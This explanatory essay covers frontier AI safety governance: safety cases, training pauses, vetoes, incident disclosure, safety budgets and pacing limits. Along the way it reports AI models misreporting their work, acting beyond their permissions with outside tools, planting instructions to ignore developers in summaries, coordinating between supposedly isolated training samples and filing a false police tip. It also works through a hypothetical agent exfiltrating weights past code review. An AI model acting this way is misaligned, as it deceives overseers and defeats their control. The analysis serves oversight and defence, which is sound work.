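Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation. According to OpenAI, the group can approve a deployment or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. The safety group can therefore advise against a launch but can't prevent one. Leadership should arguably make the decision because it is responsible for the whole company, but that includes responsibility for revenue. If the head of safety had a veto, leadership would have to persuade the person most likely to object.

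It is hard to decide whether to proceed when evidence is missing. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold. The forecast was far below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, so nobody had flight data for such conditions. Morton Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove the launch unsafe.

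A company can avoid this reversal by deciding in advance what it will do if a test is late or inconclusive. If by 1 February Larkfield has not finished testing whether reviewers catch malicious code, it can postpone the start or change the plan so that the case no longer depends on the missing result, for example by barring Mason from changing any code that runs on machines with access to the weights.

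Each condition of an approval needs a person responsible for it, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. "Approved subject to better monitoring" has none of these, and almost any change to the monitor would satisfy it. The head of research could instead let 40 engineers use Mason in February, with a limit of 1,000 tasks a day, and require a second team to finish its own search for escape routes by 1 March. If the team had not finished by then, the permission would lapse that day. Mason would do at most 28,000 tasks before anyone decided whether to expand its use, compared with 280,000 under the original plan.

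### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a frontier reinforcement learning run may start or continue. The fullest account, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by the Chinese journalist 卜, presents the guidelines as requirements, although OpenAI mostly uses "should".

Before the run, the team writes a safety case covering how it trains, contains and monitors the model. The training section describes how people and automated tools check the data, and how agents find and repair tasks that reward cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Containment requires several layers of protection and continuous attempts to break them. The monitors need high recall for known kinds of misalignment, but that doesn't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind.

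Someone else then writes a dissenting report with any flaws they find in the argument and their own assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The separate assessment may be more useful than the list of flaws. If the team puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the dissenter puts it at 1 in 100, the people deciding can see how much the disagreement matters.

The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run. Suppose each of these three would notice a particular flaw 60% of the time. If they study the case separately, the chance that they all miss the flaw is 0.4³, or about 6%. If they all rely on the same short briefing, that chance could be as high as 40%. The veto is also weaker if the chief executive can overturn it, or replace whoever cast it, without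 telling the board.

IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the research leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this should count in their performance reviews. One of the people with a veto may therefore be judging their own run. If every reported incident lowers a leader's bonus, performance reviews could also discourage leaders from looking for incidents and reporting them honestly. It would be better to reward early reports and penalise leaders for warnings they left unanswered.

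The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI adopted a different rule in August, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this as an immediate halt, but the pause depends on staff following the rule.

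The difference matters because someone can acknowledge an alert and then take hours to decide what to do. A pause triggered only by unanswered alerts would not have helped on 20 September, when staff promptly began reviewing the alert about the outside chatbot but took hours to stop the job. The 30-minute rule should have helped, provided the alert had top priority and staff had not mistakenly cleared it. A developer should therefore automate both rules.

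The guidelines call for tamper-proof records of everything agents do in reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal deployment. Internal overseers, such as the board's safety committee, should be able to read the safety case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data it wrote or grades it gave. If someone finds a new flaw that could invalidate a case, the company should immediately start a prepared plan to pause every run that relies on that case.

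After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause in the training process. In an ablation experiment, they remove one part of the training and see whether the behaviour disappears. In a resampling experiment, they let the model continue many times from the same point and count how often it misbehaves. Staff should get regular updates and be able to request the raw records. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

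OpenAI said in September that it was already introducing these recommendations and expected to revise them. The table separates the recommendations from the rules OpenAI had put into effect by then.

| Practice | Status at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol | Required since August |
| A pause if staff can't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | In force since August, with people carrying it out |
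| Public disclosure of misalignment incidents | In use since 16 September |
| Safety documentation before a run continues, dissenting reports, individual vetoes and performance reviews | Recommended, with introduction under way |
| Automatic pauses for unanswered alerts, tamper-proof records and tracing of a model's outputs | Recommended, with introduction under way |
| A framework that codifies these practices | OpenAI was still writing it |
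| Safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power | An "aspirational north star", in OpenAI's words |

By November some of this had become firmer. For example, 日本時事新聞 describes an automatic stop for research jobs that reach the internet. But a company can withdraw a rule it wrote for itself. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers' policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but rolled back that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

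### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI, for example, made these decisions under pressure that summer and autumn. The first restrictions followed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and several others overlapped.

| When | Trigger | What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | The break-in at Hugging Face | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A separate check of each workload, with new controls where needed |
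| 7 August | Tests that could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra | Some internal work on Astra | The strictest security controls, with monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| Two weeks, ending by 18 August | The break-in and the Astra results | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Stronger, attack-tested research systems and wider monitoring |
| August, with no end date given | The break-in and the Astra results | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and give more evidence of alignment |
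| Late September to 1 October | Agents that exceeded their instructions, including the model that contacted a chatbot | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Confidence that it had "additional safeguards" |
| 28 September | Poor results in alignment tests | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None, because OpenAI moved on to later models |

OpenAI itself judged whether it had met each of these conditions. It told the White House in August that it would delay Astra, but a White House official told Axios this was voluntary. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, objects that during the events around the break-in, employees also decided how quickly to resume training and evaluation after only partial repairs. It says that state attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about such decisions, and that the nonprofit that controls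 OpenAI must answer for how the company handled this one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* explains the Critical level at issue in the August tests. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote only that Astra "may" have reached this threshold, although Fortune (2026) reports that the company had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, which would have obliged it to pause development. OpenAI was right to stop some of the work anyway, because a developer should have to show that a model is safe before continuing, rather than continue until the danger is proven, as NASA did with Challenger.

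OpenAI's conditions for resuming were much weaker than its reasons for stopping. It said what kind of evidence it wanted for its largest run, but published no passing score. In September it set an even vaguer condition. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from this whether it had met the condition by 1 October. A company should write its tests for resuming on the day it stops, before the pressure to restart builds.

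The incident on 20 September came less than five weeks after OpenAI reported that its two-week pause was over. A safety case for resuming in October should have recorded the incident separately as evidence against the claim about containment and, because the monitors had worked quickly, as evidence for the claim about detection.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

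*OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and keeping it from giving up as soon as a task becomes difficult. The trade-off is real, but it explains only one of the two faults. It can explain why a model exceeds its permissions, but not why it misreports what it did, since a persistent model can still tell the truth.

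A developer that has not set an acceptable rate of misbehaviour can use the previous model as its standard, but the comparison needs a lot of data. Suppose the old model misreports its work in 20 of 1,000 test tasks and the new one does so in 30. The difference could easily be chance, so a team that wants to launch can truthfully say it found no statistically significant increase in misreporting. But the same results are compatible with an increase of just over two percentage points, which would double the old rate. If the developer has to show that the new model is no worse, these results are not enough to justify a launch, and it would have to run several thousand more tests. Matching the old model is also not enough if that model was already too dishonest.

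David Krueger, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, welcomed the decision but told Al Jazeera that nobody understands AI well enough to build it safely. Kate Devlin of King's College London objected that companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. Her objection applies even if OpenAI decided correctly, because the public can't tell whether the company had released earlier models with similar results. Still, OpenAI gave up a launch that was days or weeks away, which is good evidence that its internal tests can change a decision.

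The decision covered only the release. OpenAI would need separate arguments for letting staff use GPT-6.1 Astra or for training later models on its output. Jain said the bar is "extremely high" when the company ships a model to users. OpenAI should also keep some alignment tests away from the teams training the next model. If those teams train the model until it passes the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a pass will be much weaker evidence than it would have been in September.

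### Keeping a case current

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to keep a safety case up to date. They borrowed safety performance indicators from the self-driving car industry, where the standard UL 4600 recommends them. An indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, software can mark that claim and everything that depends on it for review. They applied the method to a safety case template about cyberattacks and suggested linking it to how a company makes decisions.

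Some events should reopen a case whatever the indicators show. These include a new capability, such as OpenAI's results for Astra in August, and a failed safeguard, such as Anthropic's disabled biological-weapons filters. An incident such as the one on 20 September should reopen the claims it contradicts even if nobody was harmed. An expiry date helps only if the case's authors must then argue it again instead of just changing the date.

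The limit on an indicator determines how often it raises false alarms and how quickly it detects a real problem. Suppose that on the fifth of each month Larkfield plants ten malicious changes among Mason's work and counts how many the reviewers miss. The table compares two possible limits on that count.

| Larkfield reopens the claim if reviewers miss | False alarms if they still catch 95% | Average wait for an alarm if they now catch only 80% |
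|---|---|---|
| 2 or more of 10 | About one a year | 1.6 monthly tests |
| 3 or more of 10 | About one every seven years | 3.1 monthly tests |

Mason's approval lasts only six months, so the stricter limit is worth an occasional false alarm. Larkfield should fix the limit before the first test, because after a bad month someone will be able to find a reason to accept three misses.

### Disclosing incidents

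Other developers may rely on an assumption that an incident has just disproved, and people outside the company may need to limit the damage. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and a procedure for publishing future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a case, which then goes onto one of three tracks.

| Track | Deadline for publication |
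|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving outside parties | Longer |

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, although legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This seems a good start, but an initial notice should be compulsory on the slow track, which is likely to contain the worst incidents. The procedure also can't replace legal deadlines. Twelve business days are at least 16 calendar days, and California allows only 15 for reporting a critical safety incident to the state.

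The six incidents would have been more useful to other developers if OpenAI had published each one with the safety claim it affects. In one, an unreleased Astra model summarized its earlier work and added instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. This undermines any claim that a model will keep following its developer's instructions throughout a long task. In another, models used an internal software repository to exchange requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate. A developer that had assumed its samples were independent would need to recheck how it isolates them and any statistics that rely on their independence.

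The earliest of the six happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. A publication deadline doesn't shorten the time before anyone notices a problem. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Developers should therefore publish the date an incident happened, the date they found it and the date they told those affected, so that readers can see where the delay arose.

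### Following one failed assumption

Suppose Larkfield approves Mason for all 400 engineers from 1 February. The safety case allows a probability of 0.0005 that approved code written by Mason copies the weights out within six months. Larkfield got this figure by multiplying a 5% chance that Mason tries, a 10% chance that reviewers miss the code, and a 10% chance that the code then gets past the limits on outgoing data. The 10% for reviewers is based on the test in which they caught 57 of 60 planted changes.

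On 5 May, the reviewers catch only four of the month's ten planted changes. An engineer discovers that a 12 April update to the review software added a short summary above each change. Version 4.2, the model behind Mason, writes the summaries, and busy reviewers have been approving changes without reading the code. None of the events that would end the case early has occurred. Mason's weights, tools and permissions are the same, and two engineers still approve every change. Only the indicator shows that one of the safety case's assumptions no longer holds.

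| Part of the case | On 1 February | On 5 May |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Reviewers read the code | Many read only Mason's model's summary |
| Evidence | 57 of 60 planted changes caught | 4 of 10 caught |
| Reviewers' chance of missing a malicious change | At most 10% | About 60% |
| Approved code copies the weights out | 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005 | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.003 |
| Total for all routes, with a limit of 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0034 |
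| Decision | 400 engineers may use Mason | Reopened |

Ten changes are a small sample, and the true chance of a miss could be as high as 85%. But even at 60% the total is more than three times the limit, so the head of research suspends Mason that afternoon without waiting for a better estimate.

Removing the summaries and letting Mason start again the next day is not enough, because reviewers have been approving changes with the summaries for 23 of the 181 days in the approval period. If Mason is equally likely to try on any day, the average chance of a miss over the six months is about 16%, and the total risk is still about 0.0012. Larkfield therefore also has to deal with the code it has already approved.

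Mason may have completed up to 230,000 tasks in those 23 days. According to the records, 460 of them changed code on machines that can read the weights. Two engineers each spend half an hour on each change, 460 hours in all, and find nothing malicious. The traffic logs contain no large transfers. Larkfield then plants 60 new changes, written by people who did not write the first set, and reviewers working without summaries catch 58.

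The same assumption supports Larkfield's claim that Mason does not secretly alter the training or testing of a later model, because that claim also relies on code review. Limits on outgoing data do not prevent such alterations. Engineers therefore also have to reread the changes to training and test code, and rerun any tests those changes affected. Until they finish, the head of research lets Mason resume only work that does not involve the weights or the training and testing of other models. She asks the dissenter and the outside reviewer to check the revised case, and adds any change to the review software to the list of changes that automatically end the case.

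## Paying for safety work and matching its pace to capability

Larkfield's engineers spent 460 hours rereading code that reviewers had approved from a summary, and nobody had budgeted for that work. A safety case also needs researchers to write it, computing power for tests and monitors, engineers to maintain the safeguards, and reviewers. The launch may have to wait while they work. The table gives an illustrative budget for Mason's six months, assuming each employee costs $500,000 a year.

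| Resource | What Larkfield uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Eight people run tests and write the case | $2 million |
| Engineers | Six people maintain the sandbox, gateway and logs | $1.5 million |
| Computing power | Tests for $1 million, and monitoring that adds 20% to Mason's $10 million computing bill | $3 million |
| Code review | Two engineers each spend ten minutes on each of 2,000 changes a day | $21 million |
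| Dissenter and outside reviewers | Four people for 12 weeks | $0.5 million |
| Delay | One month without Mason, if it does the work of 200 engineers | $8 million |

Code review takes about 83 full-time engineers and makes up three quarters of the total cost, excluding the cost of any delay. Larkfield would have to review some of this code even if people had written it, but with this much to review, busy reviewers might stop at the summary. A month's delay costs more than everything else in the table except code review, so managers will feel pressure to avoid one.

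Developers publish few figures on how much they spend on safety work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for research and development, and research led by AI used about 12%. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If half of that went to research and development, 6% would be about $300 million a quarter.

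The large developers do not regularly publish how many people they employ on safety, what a safety case costs them or how much income they lose to a delay. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has not said how much. Outsiders also bear some of the cost. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its work and relies on donations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's donors therefore paid for most of the 11 weeks it spent examining Anthropic's data.

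### Setting the budget

The simplest rule is to reserve a fixed fraction of resources for safety work. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The team doing this research broke up in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Fortune reported that it never received the promised share.

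Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the computing power it promised would have become a smaller share of its total, because the pledge covered only what the company had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing is growing about threefold a year, according to You's estimate. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 total would equal less than 7% of the total a year later and about 0.7% after three years.

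Setting the target as a share of current spending avoids this problem. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% looks small by comparison, though it measures only computing power. Nobody has shown that a third is the right amount, and a company that had to reach it within a year would probably start by relabelling existing work as safety work.

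A developer can instead decide in advance what protection a model needs at each level of capability and pay whatever that costs, so that spending rises with the danger. But if the next level requires very expensive protection, the developer has a reason to conclude that its model has not reached that level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that this incentive was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026.

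Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies partly on public goals. It requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not "hard commitments". In April it reported that it had met two of them by launching its planned "moonshot" security projects and finishing an internal report on how keeping data for longer or shorter periods could improve its safeguards. A company meets a goal of launching a project as soon as the project starts, even if the project later fails. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed ones. Its goal for internal testers to find more ways past its safeguards than outsiders find through its bug bounty programme is better, because Anthropic could spend a great deal and still miss it.

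Outsiders also grade developers. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company scored above D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The index appears twice a year and keeps most of its indicators the same, so readers can see whether a company improves.

None of these rules should use safety's share of spending as a measure of safety. Larkfield could report $28 million of safety spending on Mason if it counts code review, or $7 million if it classes that as ordinary engineering, but the protection would be the same. It could also raise the share by cutting other research. Some serious failures, such as the missing biological-weapons filters for Anthropic's contractors, are also cheap to catch.

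A more useful measure is how much risk the next million dollars would remove. Suppose Larkfield could spend it on better code review, which would halve a risk of 0.0005, or on a stronger sandbox, which would cut a risk of 0.0003 by a third. Both options add the same amount to the safety budget, but code review removes 0.00025 of risk and the sandbox only 0.0001. Larkfield should still set a minimum for staff and computing power, because a team that has to negotiate for every test will run fewer of them.

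### What a 3.6-month doubling does

On 20 November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs, and counts a model as able to do a task of that length if it succeeds half the time. Between half-yearly reports, the length grows by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

METR's estimate in early 2025 was a doubling about every seven months. The table shows how much difference the faster rate makes.

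| Age of the evidence | Growth in task length at the 2025 rate | Growth at the November 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the information about its models can be up to 30 days old at publication. Just before the next report, that information could be seven months old. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that six months is a long time when new models come out every two months. He was less worried after seeing that Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. But Anthropic decides what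 counts as significant, so it needs a definition that it can't reinterpret when a deadline is near.

Anthropic used to test its models every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because it found that teams were spending their time on repeated tests instead of better ones. One round had also finished three days late. The change was reasonable then, but at METR's new rate, models change about as much in three months as they did in six at the 2025 rate.

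Anthropic dropped two other numerical rules at the same time. It had called for using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and for leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. In an example from Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last five months, less than the longest gap between reports.

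A developer can estimate when its safety margin will run out. METR found that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If a particular harm required 100-hour tasks, the gap would be 1.9 doublings of task length, or 6.8 months. If testing and review take two months, the developer must begin the next round in less than five months. The estimate is approximate because METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and because a model that succeeds at something dangerous one time in ten may already be too dangerous.

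A claim's expiry date should depend on what the claim is about. The weights of Mason 4.2 are fixed, so a claim about what it can do goes out of date only as people find better prompts and tools for it. A claim that Larkfield's sandbox will stop an outside attacker goes out of date faster, because the attacker can use newer models as they are released. Larkfield might rely on the first claim for six months but retest the second every month.

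Hiring alone can't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator has 50 test tasks and asks three skilled people to attempt each one, to provide a comparison for the model. At 27 hours a task, this takes 4,050 hours, or a little over two people's work for a year. If tasks have to be ten times as long a year later, the same comparison takes about 41,000 hours, or 23 people's work for a year. Each attempt would also last nearly seven working weeks, and hiring more people wouldn't shorten it. Evaluators will increasingly need long tasks whose answers a computer can check without people having to do each task first.

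### How much of the work AI can do

AI models already read transcripts, look for weaknesses in sandboxes and write proofs about software. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic set a goal in its roadmap of fully automating the investigation of attacks by 1 January 2027. The company also aims to log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour.

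AI is best suited to work that people can check easily. An engineer can try a sandbox escape that a model reports, and a proof checker can verify a proof it writes. But if a model reports that another model has no dangerous goals, nobody can confirm this without repeating much of the investigation. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments while also being able to deceive people and manipulate evidence. Assessments should then consider carefully whether AI has tampered with the key evidence.

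Larkfield's staff can recheck a random sample of a model's gradings. If they recheck 300 and find no mistakes, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the gradings are wrong. This works well for careless errors, but a deceptive model would need to falsify only the one or two results that decided the case, so people should check all of those themselves.

Automation also leaves the slowest human steps in place. Suppose a safety case takes 12 weeks, nine for tests and analysis that AI could do and three for people to argue about the result and decide. If AI does its part ten times faster, the whole case takes 3.9 weeks. However fast the AI becomes, the case will still take at least three weeks, so the process can become at most four times faster. If the work grows in proportion to the length of tasks that models can do, two doublings of that length would cancel this speedup in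 about seven months. Larkfield could save more time by letting reviewers follow the work from the start, but it should not shorten the three weeks just because a new model is ready.

### Acting alone

A developer that waits for its safety work to catch up may be overtaken by one that doesn't. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause anyway. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of the most capable models protect their weights at roughly RAND's security level 4, but it commits Anthropic only to maintaining or improving its present security, which is designed to meet a lower standard.

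Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful companies carried on. He also expects a long period in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't convince outsiders that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period might seem to be raising a false alarm, and its rivals would gain customers. He thinks teams get more done when their goals are ambitious but achievable, and that the old policy's future security requirements were unachievable without a pause that could have lasted years.

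Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They think Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used an escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its own models added little risk. They also value the new reports on internal models. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added openness, and they point out that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

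Mowshowitz is much more critical. He says the policy contains no real commitments, since Anthropic decides what counts as a "strong argument" for safety and can rewrite the policy. It also has no gate that a model must pass before release. He fears that a company with no plan to pause will become unable to pause in practice. He also notices a gap in the policy's promises about competitors, shown in the last row of the table.

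| Situation | What Anthropic promises for its most capable models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors at that level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
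| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Mowshowitz thinks the last situation is the most likely. If Anthropic went ahead mainly because competitors' models made the added risk small, its policy would require approval from the board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints directors. Anthropic would also have to explain publicly how its safeguards compare with its competitors'. These rules make such a decision harder to hide but don't prevent it.

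Karnofsky is right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep is useless in a safety case. But his argument depends on the world being safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Outsiders can't verify that, and any developer could say the same about itself. His argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic can't make less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or investment for the roadmap, and board approval before the company deploys a model above a set capability. Neither would put Anthropic far behind a rival. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn promises to pause even if others didn't.

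Williams and Freund add that if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. The company has since moved in that direction. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency is no longer enough and calls for a larger government role.

### Slowing capability instead

If safety work can't keep up, developers could slow the development of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do this on 12 September 2026. At the time, METR was gathering data that showed Anthropic speeding up. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's later proposals for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement.

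OpenAI proposed limits that developers would share. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as the common measure in an essay. Developers would not cross his first limit until they could monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. Eight days after the essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, set out a broader plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, says it would require safeguards before each step up in capability.

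Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. It is usually calculated from the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. That drop in loss lowers perplexity only from 2.7 to 2.1, so a small error in setting the limit could allow a large gain in ability.

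In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. By Anthropic's figures, GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on its index of capabilities. The difference came from later training. A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. This objection seems to rule out loss as the only limit, though loss could still be one of several.

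Companies' figures also aren't comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. Even on a shared test, the average loss per token could mislead, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 100 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 80 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, both have a total loss of 80 and predict the passage equally well. An independent tester could keep a secret set of texts and measure each model's loss per character.

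*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and more than half of all computing power goes to serving customers. Companies would log what each processor does and publish audited totals. Dean and Larsen admit that companies determined to cheat could defeat basic logs, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to confirm such a large cut, but not to check whether a company uses 6% or 3% of its computing power for safety.

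A limit on the share would also need regular tightening. If a company's total computing power grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing power has, then after about ten months 20% of the total will be more than 66% was at the start.

Agreements between competitors also have to comply with antitrust law, which in the United States generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. An agreement not to build better models could look like such a restriction. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber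 of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

Pachocki's plan may reduce this problem, because each company would adopt the limits on its own. But a court could still infer an agreement if rivals discussed the limits and then adopted the same ones. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, though its answer would not stop customers from suing. A limit set by law would give companies much better protection, because they would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. It would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary plan.
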